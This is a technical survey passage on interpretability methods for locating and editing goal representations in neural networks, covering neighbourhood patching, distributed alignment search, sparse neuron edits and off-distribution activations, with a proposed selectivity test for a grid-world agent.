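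Much smaller edits worked when the researchers selected neurons by their effect on the output. Strengthening 14 neurons for France, 26 for India or 8 for South Korea moved the model's answers toward that country. The single-layer decoder tracked these changes as well as the all-layer one did, although using it to make changes had worked poorly. In GPT-OSS-20B, the equivalent would be to look for the heads and neurons that most affect the choice between two moves, edit those, and use the cognitive map only to check whether the decoded goal also shifts.

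## Does patching a neighbourhood of tokens work where one token fails?

If several tokens hold copies of the goal's location, patching only one may leave the agent's move unchanged. Patching them together might work, but researchers first have to guess which tokens hold the copies. In neighbourhood patching, they use the geometry of the task to guess, and patch a token together with the tokens for nearby places. Experiments on images and on prompts with worked examples have found groups of tokens that change the answer when patched, where patching smaller sites fails, although these groups do not always follow the geometry.

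### Which tokens are neighbours?

The 7×7 grid from earlier starts each row with a label and ends it with a line break. Suppose that the label, each of the seven cells and the line break take up one token each. A row then has nine tokens, and the cell at row r, column c has the token position

```
position = 9r + c + 1
```

counting from 0 at the label of row 0. The G at row 3, column 5 is at position 33. The cell to its left is at position 32, but the cell above it is at 24 and the cell below it at 42, each nine tokens away.

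Neighbours by sequence distance are therefore mostly cells in the same row. A window that reaches the cells directly above and below the G must cover 19 tokens, only five of which are the G or cells one step from it. Neighbours by grid distance are the cells within a given number of steps along rows and columns. Researchers can also count steps along open paths, to account for walls. The cells at row 1, column 3 and row 1, column 5 are two steps apart on the grid, but the wall between them makes the agent's route four steps long.

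A third option is to patch a segment, a group of tokens that belong together in the task, such as the cells of a corridor, the image tokens that show an object, or a whole strip of a picture. A segment can include tokens that don't correspond to a location. For instance, the line break after a row could carry a summary of the row, much as semicolons carried connections in the maze models.

Only part of a neighbourhood can contribute in GPT-OSS-20B, because its tokens can't attend to later tokens. The cells directly above the old and new goals come before both goals in the prompt, so patching these cells has no effect. Vision encoders usually don't have this limit, because their tokens can attend in both directions.

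### Two copies of one fact

As described earlier, restoring and corrupting can give different results about which tokens matter. The table shows this for two tokens, A and B, that account for the entire difference between a clean run and a corrupted one. An entry is 1 if the patch changes whether the model behaves correctly and 0 otherwise.

| | Restore A | Restore B | Restore both | Corrupt A | Corrupt B | Corrupt both |
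|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either token is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The model needs both | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Corrupting reveals redundant copies only if it includes both. The interaction term measures how far the joint effect departs from the separate ones:

```
interaction(A, B) = effect(A and B) - effect(A) - effect(B)
```

For redundant copies, it is 1 when corrupting and −1 when restoring. For tokens that the model needs together, the signs are the other way round. The same reversal holds for graded scores. Let f(a, b) be the model's score, with a and b equal to 1 for a clean token and 0 for a corrupted one. Then

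```
restoring:   f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0)
corrupting:  f(1,0) + f(0,1) - f(1,1) - f(0,0)
```

The two expressions always add up to zero. A positive interaction therefore means redundancy only if the researchers were corrupting.

Researchers can therefore check whether A and B are the only tokens that matter by patching a moved goal in both directions. If they are, a positive interaction in one direction implies an equally large negative one in the other. If both interactions are positive, some of the effect must depend on tokens outside the pair, for example on further copies that still favour the recipient's own goal.

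The interaction also depends on the measure. Two tokens can seem to interact when researchers count flips or compare probabilities, even though their effects on the logits are additive.

### Strips of an image

Cui and colleagues found that patching a neighbourhood of tokens worked where patching the objects' own tokens did not. They showed five vision-language models pictures of three items in a row, such as coloured squares, and asked, for example, for the colour of the square to the left of the green one. They trained linear probes on the squares' image tokens, as they enter the language model, to predict whether a square was on the left, in the middle or on the right. When they applied the same probes to the background, tokens above and below the left-hand square were also classified as "left", so the information about order formed strips across the picture.

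Cui and colleagues then tested whether the model uses the strips. For example, if the recipient picture had a red square on the left and a blue one on the right, the donor picture had them swapped. They replaced the tokens of each square in the recipient with those of the same-coloured square in the donor. Every place kept its colour, but the tokens on the left now carried the code for "right". A model that relies on this code should change its answer from red to blue.

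In Qwen2-VL-7B, replacing only the squares' tokens did not reliably change the answer at any layer. Replacing them together with the tokens of their background strips reliably changed the answer from the input up to about layer 24. These results are averages over 100 pairs of pictures, and the other models behaved similarly.

But the strips are much larger than the squares. A picture takes up 12×12 tokens in this model, a square covers 2×2, and a strip is four tokens wide. If the strips run the full height of the picture, the two of them contain 96 of the 144 tokens, while the two squares contain 8. In Pixtral, the strips are only as wide as the squares, and would contain 60 of the 225 tokens if they also run the full height. That makes it less likely that the strips worked merely because they covered most of the picture, but patching random sets of 60 tokens would test this more directly.

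A further experiment supports redundancy. Cui and colleagues removed the encoder's information about order by replacing each square's tokens with those of the same square alone in the middle of a picture, and the background tokens with those of an empty picture. The models' accuracy dropped but stayed above chance (one in three). In this setting, patching only the squares' tokens did change the answer, in layers 11 to 20. The language model apparently computes the order itself at the squares' tokens, and this second copy has little effect on the answer while the encoder's copy is intact.

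Song and colleagues compared sites of three sizes: the tokens inside the two objects' bounding boxes, the rows or columns through the objects, and all image tokens. When they patched between pictures in which the objects had changed places, the strips worked better than the boxes, and all image tokens worked best, restoring the answer almost every time at their peak. A second experiment measured how often a patch changed the answer, averaged over all layers:

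| Image tokens patched | LLaVA | InternVL | Pixtral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects and strips | 34.0% | 11.6% | 5.1% |
| All | 62.9% | 69.1% | 51.2% |

The averages include late layers, where the image tokens no longer matter, so they understate the best results. Still, the strips alone were far from sufficient in two of the three models.

This seems to conflict with the findings of Cui and colleagues, who also tested a Pixtral model, but the two patches transfer different things. Cui and colleagues moved tokens from one side of the picture to the other, which changed the code for the side but kept the colours. Song and colleagues replaced tokens in place, so each strip kept its side and received information about a different object. Their results suggest that tokens outside both strips also carry some information about which object is where.

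### All the examples at once

Language models can learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) gave Llama-3.2-3B five examples of a simple task, such as writing a word in capitals or writing it twice. They averaged the activations from ten prompts for one task, put the average into prompts for another, and counted how often the model then performed the first task on the new word.

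Patching the last token of the examples never did this at any of the 28 layers, although a probe could identify the task there with 100% accuracy. Patching the first token of the new question did not work either. Patching larger groups at layer 8 gave very different results for prompts that asked for a repeated word and received activations from the capitals task:

| Tokens patched | Model switched task |
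|---|---|
| Input and output of the last example | 0% |
| Inputs of all examples | 0% |
| Outputs of all examples | 94% |
| All tokens of all examples | 96% |

Patching the inputs is a control for patching many tokens at once, and its failure shows that the choice of tokens matters. This failure is expected, because the inputs are ordinary words in both tasks and only the outputs indicate the task. Replacing all the outputs replaces nearly everything that distinguishes the two prompts. The change in the effect with depth is more informative. The effect was much weaker at layer 12 and almost gone by layer 16, so by then the later tokens must already have received the relevant information from the examples.

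Patching one to three output positions had no effect, patching ten worked 10% of the time, and patching all of them worked about 90% of the time. Adding noise to the last token of the examples left accuracy unchanged at every layer. These results are consistent with the task being represented redundantly across examples, so that the model can still infer the original task from the others when one is damaged or replaced.

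However, the 94% is one of the best results. The average across all 56 ordered pairs of tasks was 16.7%, and only seven pairs reached 50%. Cheng and Zhang attribute these low rates to the format of the answers, since even adding a full stop to the capitalised word prevented the switch. Shuffling the activations among positions did not fully remove the effect, although they write that it did. In their table, 55% of prompts for the capitals and repetition tasks still switched, compared with 95% without shuffling, so much of the effect in this pair evidently did not depend on which token received which activation.

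The comparison with a moved goal is also imperfect. A prompt with five examples presents the task five times, while the grid contains only one G, so any redundant copies of the goal's location would have to come from the network's own processing.

### One token among many predictions

A failed single-token patch can also reflect how researchers average their results. TabPFN is a transformer that predicts missing values in a table after reading rows with known values. Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, using a table where the value to predict was a·b + c. With one row to predict, they patched each of the 265 tokens in turn. Patching the token for the missing value restored the prediction completely, and patching any other token had a negligible effect at most. With 64 rows to predict, patching any single token failed to restore the prediction.

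Gupta and colleagues explain that the signal is averaged over the rows, so any single token has too little effect on it. The arithmetic supports this, since patching one token can restore at most 1/64 of the average, or 1.6%, if each of the 64 predictions depends mainly on its own token and all are equally affected. The average difference between the clean and corrupted predictions was also small, which makes any recovery score unreliable.

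A joint patch would then have to include the tokens for all the missing values. In a similar test with 512 rows, replacing the output of one attention part at these tokens in every row restored about 100% of the prediction at the second-to-last or last layer. Failure at one token was therefore not evidence that each prediction was spread over many tokens.

In their second task, the model had to predict the square of the sum of 50 features, and they corrupted ten of these. No single group of features restored the prediction at any layer. This is unsurprising because each group contributes only part of the sum, and squaring adds interactions between features. For example, shifting two features back by 3 each changes the square by 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 more than the two separate shifts combined.

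### How far does a disturbance spread?

Researchers could choose the size of a neighbourhood by measuring how far a change at one token travels. Miyanishi and Morimura (2026), in *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, did this for two small networks, HRM and TRM, that solve mazes and Sudokus by applying the same modules many times. Each cell has two vectors, called low-level and high-level, which the network updates in turn. The researchers added random noise to one vector at cell v and recorded the change at every cell u:

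```
change(u, v) = length of [activation at u with noise at v
                          - activation at u without noise]

locality(v)  = sum of change(u, v) over u in N(v)
               / sum of change(u, v) over all u
```

The neighbourhood N(v) of a cell v contains the cells at most one step away along the path in mazes, the cells in the same 3×3 box in Sudoku, and the cells in the same coloured object in a third kind of puzzle. The score is the share of the total change that falls inside N(v), and the baseline is the share expected for random neighbourhoods of the same size.

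| Setting | Baseline | Locality |
|---|---|---|
| HRM, maze, high-level vectors | 0.026 | 0.373 |
| TRM, maze, high-level vectors | 0.026 | 0.580 |
| TRM, maze, low-level vectors | 0.026 | 0.032 |
| 3D rooms, where visual features enter the second module | 0.359 | 0.479 |

In TRM, noise in the high-level vectors stayed mostly nearby within one round of updates but spread almost everywhere from one round to the next, with a score of only 0.039. The researchers conclude that the high-level vectors write information locally and that repeated rounds carry it further.

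For the 3D rooms, they used MTU3D, a model that finds objects in scans of indoor scenes, and counted roughly the seven nearest objects as neighbours. Corrupting one object's features at the input affected nearby objects somewhat more than chance. Patching inside the model's later encoder had effects near the baseline in all four layers, even though attention there favoured nearby objects. So attention to neighbours does not by itself show that information about a place stays near it.

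A high score can also arise without any communication between neighbours, because N(v) includes v itself. Suppose noise changes v by 5 units, its neighbours by 2 in total and all other cells by 3. The locality is then 7/10, but leaving v out of both totals lowers it to 2/5. The second figure is more relevant to neighbourhood patching, because researchers want to know which other tokens to patch along with v.

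The score also doesn't measure whether a goal has been transferred. Noise, like zeros and averages, specifies no new location, and the score includes changes in activations whether or not they affect the answer. For a moved goal, researchers can subtract the recipient run's activations from the donor run's at each token and measure how the difference varies with distance from the two goal cells. This needs no patch and would show which tokens could matter, but not which of them the model uses.

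### Why a large enough set always works

If researchers replace every token's vector at one layer, all later layers receive the donor's vectors, and a model that answers immediately must give the donor's answer. Gupta and colleagues observed this in TabPFN, where replacing the whole residual stream at any layer restored about 100% of the prediction. They describe this as consistent with a highly distributed representation, but it would also happen in a network that kept everything in one token.

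As a neighbourhood grows, its effect must therefore approach that of replacing the input, wherever the network keeps the information. An effect that rises with radius is no evidence that the information is near the goal. It has to rise faster than it does for random sets of the same size. (As noted earlier, even a patch to the whole prompt at one layer can fail if GPT-OSS-20B then writes new reasoning.)

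The number of tokens is only a rough measure of size, since patching the two changed cells at layer 0 already amounts to using the donor's prompt. One could also report how much of the difference between the runs a set S contains:

```
share(S) = sum over i in S of |donor(i, l) - recipient(i, l)|²
           / the same sum over all tokens
```

At layer 0, this share is 100% for the two changed cells, and it falls in later layers as the difference spreads. If two sets have equal shares but only one changes the move when patched, the model probably relies more on that set.

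### A radius test for the goal

No published study appears to have tried patching neighbourhoods of increasing radius for a goal in a text grid. Arghal and colleagues patched only the changed cells and the whole grid, which are the smallest and largest sites such a test would use.

The test could use the same pairs of grids. Because moving the goal changes two cells, the neighbourhood of radius r should include every cell within r steps of either the old or the new goal. For the pair shown earlier, this gives:

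| Radius | Cells patched | Cells whose activations can differ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | 7 |
| 2 | 23 | 14 |
| 3 | 37 | 21 |
| 4 | 47 | 26 |
| 5 | 49 | 27 |

The last column leaves out the cells before the 23rd, which are identical in both runs. At radius 2, a neighbourhood contains more than half of the cells that can have any effect, so it is hard to distinguish the effects of near and far cells on small grids. A 15×15 grid would be better, although the model solves fewer grids of that size.

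Each random set should contain the two changed cells and the same number of other cells that can differ as the neighbourhood. At radius 1, this compares the five neighbours with five cells drawn at random from the remaining 25. If the random sets left out the changed cells, they would do worse at low layers simply because they lacked those cells. A second comparison could use sets chosen by distance in the prompt, because a cell next to the G in the prompt may receive information from it whether or not the two are neighbours in the maze.

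Whether patching a neighbourhood can work depends on the layer. Patching the whole grid at layer 7 never changed the move, so patching fewer grid tokens there is unlikely to change it. Researchers should first run the layer-by-layer test suggested earlier, once for the changed cells and once for the whole grid. If patching the whole grid still changes the move at later layers than patching the changed cells does, the goal's location has spread to other grid tokens, and the radius test can show how far. If both patches stop changing the move at the same layer, the information probably went straight from the G to tokens outside the grid, and patching a neighbourhood of cells will not recover it.

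Researchers would also want to find the smallest set of tokens that works, without assuming how the tokens are arranged. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* comes closest, with a greedy search for the text tokens that carry a target's location in MolmoAct2. The search starts with none and adds tokens step by step to increase the joint effect, until it reaches 75% of the effect of patching all 79 text tokens considered. At layer 18, it found four tokens: the object's name, the full stop after the instruction, the word "The" after that, and a "the" later in the prompt. Three of these do not name anything in the scene, so patching the object's neighbours would have missed them. At layers 19 to 21, the search needed ten or eleven tokens.

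In every set, removing any one token lowered the effect below 75%. When the researchers changed the random seed for the robot's movements, the sets kept 72% to 90% of the effect, but these tests used the same pairs of objects as the search.

Greedy search can miss two tokens that work only together, as in the two-token example, because adding either one alone has no effect. Starting from the full set and removing tokens one at a time avoids this. But if the model keeps redundant copies of the information, this method discards all but one of them, so the set it finds is sufficient but doesn't include every place where the information is kept. To look for other copies, researchers could patch everything except that set and check whether the move still changes.

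In a grid world, the search would also have to work across different mazes, where the same token position represents different things. Researchers could describe tokens by role, such as "the old goal", "the cell below the new goal" or "the line break after the goal's row". They could then search for a sufficient set of roles in one group of mazes and test that set in another. The candidates should include line breaks and row labels, since the radius test leaves them out.

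## Can an edit change the goal or location and nothing else?

A whole-activation patch copies everything the donor run stored at that site. If the two grids differ only in the goal's location, the copy includes the new location and anything the model has computed from it, such as the distance, the route and the best move. If the agent's cell or the walls differ too, the copy may include those. The patch can show that something at the site affects the move, but not which part of the activation does. Narrower edits are meant to replace only the information about the goal, so that the model still plans from the agent's cell and around the walls in its own grid.

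### Adding a difference of means

The simplest narrow edit uses averages. Researchers average the activations at one site over many grids with the goal in the old cell, do the same for the new cell, and add the difference:

```
new activation = activation + mean(goal in new cell) - mean(goal in old cell)
```

The edits that used spatial IDs and quadrant directions in vision-language models were of this kind. Averaging cancels only what is unrelated to the goal. When the goal is on the right of the grid, the best move is more often RIGHT, so the difference between the averages also contains whatever the model stores about its next move. Balancing the best moves between the two groups of grids would reduce this problem. The edit also adds the same vector to every activation, however strongly the activation encoded the old goal, so it can change the encoded goal too much or too little.

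### Swapping a learned subspace

A subspace swap avoids this by overwriting the old value. For a single direction v of length 1, the edit is

```
new activation = recipient + (v · donor - v · recipient) v
```

The activation now has the donor's value along v and keeps the recipient's values in all perpendicular directions. To swap k directions at once, researchers make them the rows of a matrix W, all of length 1 and perpendicular to each other:

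```
new activation = recipient + W^T W (donor - recipient)
```

If k equals the size of the activation, 2,880 in GPT-OSS-20B, this is an ordinary whole-activation patch.

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and others introduced in 2023, finds W by training. For a moved goal it would work as follows:

1. Choose a site and a value of k, and start with random directions.
2. Run the model on two grids that differ in the goal, the agent's cell and the walls, and save the activations at the site.
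3. Work out the desired answer: the best move from the recipient's agent, around the recipient's walls, to the donor's goal.
4. Swap the subspace and read off the probability of that move.
5. Adjust W by gradient descent to raise this probability, leaving the model's weights alone, and repeat with many pairs.
6. Test W on new pairs. The share of desired answers is the interchange intervention accuracy.

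Step 3 determines what the method can find. With pairs that have the same agent and walls, the method could not distinguish the goal from the chosen move, which is also true of whole-activation patches.

### Editing a few neurons, at one layer or several

The directions in W usually mix all the numbers in an activation. A sparse edit changes only a few numbers, or neurons. Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, searched for such edits among the outputs of the attention heads at the last token, in all layers at once. For neuron j, the edit is

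```
new a_j = a_j + s_j × (mean of a_j when the model does the task
                       - mean of a_j when it does not)
```

where at most n of the factors s_j differ from zero. They estimate each neuron's effect by multiplying its difference of means by the gradient of the right answer's logit, and start with the n neurons that have the largest estimates. Then they repeatedly adjust the choice of neurons and the factors. These adjustments matter because neurons interact. Even among the 16 neurons with the highest estimates for one task, some lowered the right answer's logit when edited alone.

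Ernst and colleagues tested three models on 12 tasks, such as naming a country's capital, without giving any examples in the prompt. Editing 64 neurons raised average accuracy to between 86% and 98%, depending on the model and type of task. Without the repeated adjustments, accuracy was between 53% and 74%. Spreading the edit over layers helped substantially when it used fewer than 64 neurons, but with 64 or more, a single layer was enough. They tested only one layer this way, a third of the way through the model, while the 64 neurons chosen from any layer were mostly in middle and later layers. A better-placed single layer might have needed fewer neurons.

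An edit that changes only a few neurons can still affect more than the goal or location. When Ernst and colleagues used 256 neurons to make a model write about a chosen concept, 81 neurons appeared in more than 80% of the edits, even though the concepts had little in common. Those neurons probably help to express concepts in general. Similarly, an edit for "goal at row 3, column 1" could include neurons that affect any choice of move.

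Subspace swaps can also extend over several layers. At each layer in a chosen set, researchers apply

```
new activation(l) = current(l) + W_l^T W_l (donor(l) - current(l))
```

where current(l) already includes the effects of the edits at earlier layers. They train all the matrices W_l together. Zhang, Meroño-Peñuela and Simperl (2026), in *Can LLMs Faithfully Solve Ontology Engineering Tasks?*, used this method to change what kind of thing Qwen3-8B takes a subject to be. With Australia as the donor, for example, the model should complete "Amsterdam is an instance of" with "country", but should still place Amsterdam in the Netherlands. They scored how often the target answer changed as intended and how often other answers survived:

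| Edit | Target changed | Other answers kept | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected numbers, one layer | 44.1% | 40.9% | 42.5% |
| DAS, one layer | 58.9% | 57.9% | 58.4% |
| DAS also trained to keep other answers, one layer | 52.7% | 65.8% | 59.2% |
| The same, four adjacent layers | 59.0% | 74.1% | 66.6% |

Most of the gain from editing four layers came from keeping the other answers unchanged. The four-layer edit used 256 directions per layer and did better than a two-layer edit with 512 per layer. Both used 1,024 directions in total, so the total number of directions does not explain the gain.

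The averages are less impressive than they look. Zhang and colleagues kept only prompts that the unedited model answered correctly, so an edit that did nothing would score about 50%, because it would change none of the targets but keep every other answer. The first edit in the table scores lower than that. The best single-layer versions of DAS also used large subspaces, with 1,024 or 2,048 of the activation's 4,096 dimensions.

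### A pathway the model does not normally use

A subspace swap can produce exactly the intended answer without touching the information that the model normally uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* demonstrates this with a network that copies a number x from input to output through three hidden units:

```
h1 = x      h2 = 0      h3 = x
output = 0 × h1 + 2 × h2 + 1 × h3 = x
```

The number reaches the output through h3. The first unit varies with the input but is disconnected, meaning it has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning it could change the output but is 0 for every input. If the recipient's input is 1 and the donor's is 5, swapping the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the first two units, changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the donor's number. The difference in the disconnected unit has activated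 the dormant one, while h3 still contains the recipient's number.

Transformer MLPs have many dimensions in which this can happen. In GPT-2 small, each MLP computes 3,072 hidden numbers, and a matrix reduces them to the 768 numbers that the MLP adds to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation have no effect on anything later. The paper used DAS to find a single direction for the order of the two names in the earlier sentences about John and Mary. The percentages below show how much the logit difference between the names fell. At 100%, the two names have equal logits.

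| Patch at the last token, layer 8 | Inside the MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction, minus the part that later components ignore | 13.5% | 127.5% |

Inside the MLP, swapping one direction had a much larger effect than swapping the whole activation, and removing the ignored part eliminated most of that effect. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks. Each part of the residual stream is used by at least one later component, so there the paper removed the part ignored by three attention heads known to choose the name.

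Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. In their view, the swap reveals something about how the network's representations are arranged, and the toy network can be understood as copying x in two different ways. They also argue that the check rejects good directions. Removing the ignored part of the h3 direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and by their calculation the swap then turns an input of 1 into 1.8 instead of 5.

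The formula for a swap assumes a vector of length 1, but that calculation uses a shorter one. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the loss worse, but after rescaling the output is 5 again. The same is true of the supposedly illusory direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, because a network with one output depends on only one direction. The toy network therefore cannot show whether the check separates good directions from bad ones. The check is more informative in GPT-2, where the matrix's output can depend on up to 768 directions.

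Their other objections concern the experiments. The MLP direction changed the answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They point out that a fall of about 50% in the logit difference could mean that a probability fell from 0.505 to 0.5025. But GPT-2's average lead was 3.5 logits, so a fall of 46.7% is about 1.6 logits, which is too large to dismiss. Their objection to a second experiment is stronger. It trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so the direction only had to return the donor's answer and need not work for any other fact. The experiment with names did use new names, objects and sentence templates for testing.

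The two sides agree on most of the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search for the order of the names, they also got about 4% inside the MLP, compared with 70% in the residual stream. Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, which says that the effect is strongest when DAS overfits to a small dataset and that edits to the residual stream are safer. The two sides still disagree about whether a direction like the one in the MLP belongs to the model's own computation. The original paper has the better evidence on this, because DAS found a direction with an even stronger effect after the MLP's weights were replaced with random ones. DAS can evidently find an effective direction at such a site regardless of what the MLP has learned.

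For a moved goal, this favours editing the residual stream and comparing each subspace swap with a swap of the whole activation. The residual stream is safer because everything later layers compute at a token starts from it. But this holds only for the edited token, and the goal's location may also reach the answer through other tokens.

### Activations that no input produces

In the toy network, the swap set h2 to 2, although h2 is 0 for every input. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, measured how far edits move activations from those a model produces naturally. They tested difference-of-means edits, sparse autoencoder reconstructions and a variant of DAS, all in language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used the earth mover's distance, which is roughly how far the points of one set must move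 to turn it into the other. All three methods produced activations further from the natural ones than a second sample of natural activations was.

Replacing only part of an activation can produce one that never occurs naturally. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 around zero. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. In a grid world, a site may contain both the goal's location and the move that the model has chosen. If an edit replaces only the goal, the activation may combine a goal on the left with a plan to go RIGHT, which may never occur naturally. Such a mismatch is more likely the more precisely the edit isolates the goal, at least in layers where the model has already worked out its move.

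Divergence is not always harmful. Grant and colleagues count it as harmless for many purposes if later layers ignore the change, or if they use only the sign of a number and the edit changes only its size. It is harmful when it activates a pathway that natural inputs leave silent. In their example, a network assigns an activation to class A if the sum of three ReLU units is positive. They edit two class B activations by adding the difference between the classes' means:

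| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first case | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second case | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, both cases | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first case, edited | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second case, edited | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both edits change the class to A, but the first does it entirely through unit 3, which no natural input activates. An experimenter who only looked at the class would count both as successes. An edit can also have no visible side effect in one context but cause an error in another. Grant and colleagues extend the example so that a number from the context can make the network choose a third class, C. The edited network switches to C when this number exceeds 0.75, and the unedited one when it exceeds 1. Testing every context is impossible, so they recommend measuring the divergence and trying the edit in several contexts.

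Their remedy adds a second term to the training of DAS. For each edited activation, they average natural activations from inputs that have the values the edit is meant to produce, then penalise the distance from this average:

```
loss = DAS loss + ε × [½ |edited - average|² - ½ cosine(edited, average)]
```

With a small ε, the edits to a 7-billion-parameter model stayed closer to natural activations and were just as accurate. On a small synthetic task, replacing the DAS loss with a version of the new term reduced the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and the learned directions worked better on classes left out of training. Grant and colleagues stress that smaller divergence doesn't rule out hidden pathways, and they have no general method for telling harmful cases from harmless ones. An average can also be a poor target. In the example above, the average of the two class A activations gives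 a sum of 0, so the network would not assign it to A.

Grid worlds offer a better target, because researchers can write out the grid that the edit is supposed to imitate, with the recipient's agent and walls and the donor's goal. Running the model on this third grid gives a reference activation for each edit:

```
relative distance = |edited - reference| / |recipient - reference|
```

A value of 0 means the edit reproduced a natural activation, and a value of 1 or more means it brought the activation no closer to the reference. The measure works only where the token positions correspond, so it suits the grid and the template tokens before the reasoning better than the reasoning text.

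### Features that correlate and features that matter

Researchers often choose which feature to edit by how well its activity predicts something. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, explain why this can go wrong. Natural inputs show how a model responds to the changes in activations that occur among those inputs, but not to other changes. Two networks could have identical outputs, correlations and probe results on all the natural data and still respond differently to an edit in a new direction.

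In their example, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" with a probability of 0.349. Setting the highest-ranked autoencoder feature to zero hardly changed this, although the edit was four times as large as the same edit to the feature ranked 23rd, which raised the probability to 0.403. They picked this example after seeing the results, but the pattern held more widely. They estimated each edit's effect with the gradient of the output:

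```
estimated effect = average over prompts of (edit · gradient of output)
```

Across four combinations of model and autoencoder, the gradient correctly predicted whether removing a feature would raise or lower the output in 91% to 97% of the cases where removal had any effect. Linear probes were right in only 17% to 35% of those cases, which is worse than guessing. Part of the gap arises because the probes read only the last token, so they predict no change for a feature that is active only at earlier tokens.

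For a moved goal, the output in this formula could be the logit of LEFT minus the logit of RIGHT, and the edit could be the donor's value of a feature minus the recipient's. Researchers could then rank all the features at a site by their expected effect on the logit difference, using one forward and one backward pass. But a gradient describes small changes, and the change needed to move a goal may not be small. Researchers would still have to make the top-ranked edits, separately and together, because the estimates ignore interactions between features.

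### A selectivity test for a moved goal

A selective edit to the goal should usually change the best move and the distance to the goal too, but not the agent's cell or the walls. To test this, the recipient can be the usual 7×7 grid, which has a wall at row 4, column 3. The donor can be the earlier grid whose best move is DOWN, with the agent at row 1, column 1 and the goal at row 3, column 1, but with row 4, column 3 now open.

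After the edit, researchers ask the model in separate runs for its next move, the goal's cell, the agent's cell and whether row 4, column 3 is a wall. Different kinds of edit predict different answers:

| What the edit transferred | Move | Goal reported at | Agent reported at | Row 4, column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | RIGHT | 3, 5 | 3, 3 | Wall |
| Only the goal | LEFT | 3, 1 | 3, 3 | Wall |
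| Only the chosen move | DOWN | 3, 5 | 3, 3 | Wall |
| The whole grid | DOWN | 3, 1 | 1, 1 | Open |

The questions should come after the grid in the prompt, so they don't change the grid's activations and researchers can apply the same edit each time. The model must answer all the questions correctly for both grids before any edit. After the edit, it should answer straight away or write new reasoning.

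The main score should be the share of pairs in which every answer is right, because an average would give credit to edits that do nothing. The test also needs two controls. First, when the donor has a different agent and different walls but the same goal, the edit should change no answer. Second, patching the whole activation at the same site should change the reports about the agent and the walls. If it doesn't, those reports don't depend on the site, and a narrow edit there would pass this part of the test automatically.

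Failures on different parts of the test would mean different things:

- **The move stays the same.** If the reported goal also stays the same, the edit was too weak, or the model used another copy of the location. If the reported goal changes, the edit reached the information used for reports but not enough of what determines the move.
- **The move changes but the reported goal does not.** A change to DOWN suggests that the edit transferred the donor's decision. A change to LEFT could mean that planning and reporting use different copies of the goal's location.
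- **The reported agent moves.** The subspace may contain both locations. Or the model may store where the goal is relative to the agent, in which case moving the goal left and moving the agent right are partly the same edit.
- **The reported walls change.** If they match the donor's walls, the edit has copied too much of the map. If they match neither grid, it has probably damaged the activation.

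A similar test on a simpler network suggests that locations may be hard to edit cleanly. In *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, Liu and Chen (2026) trained a recurrent network with a hidden state of 192 numbers to predict the motion of two colliding objects. They edited the hidden state once, along four directions, then let the network predict 12 further steps without correction. To pass, an edit had to produce the intended motion, preserve what should not change, and do better than random edits and edits meant for a different target. Edits to an object's velocity passed, but edits to its position failed the controls for specificity.

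Nobody appears to have run the full test on a language model agent. The maze and taxi edits changed a connection or a location and produced suitable moves, but the experiments did not include questions about the rest of the scene. In GPT-OSS-20B, adding a direction for a move worked no better than adding a random direction, so researchers would first have to find an edit that redirects the agent at all. A reasonable first attempt would be to train DAS on the residual stream of the grid tokens, starting at the earliest layers, because patching the full activations of the changed cells is certain to work at layer 0.
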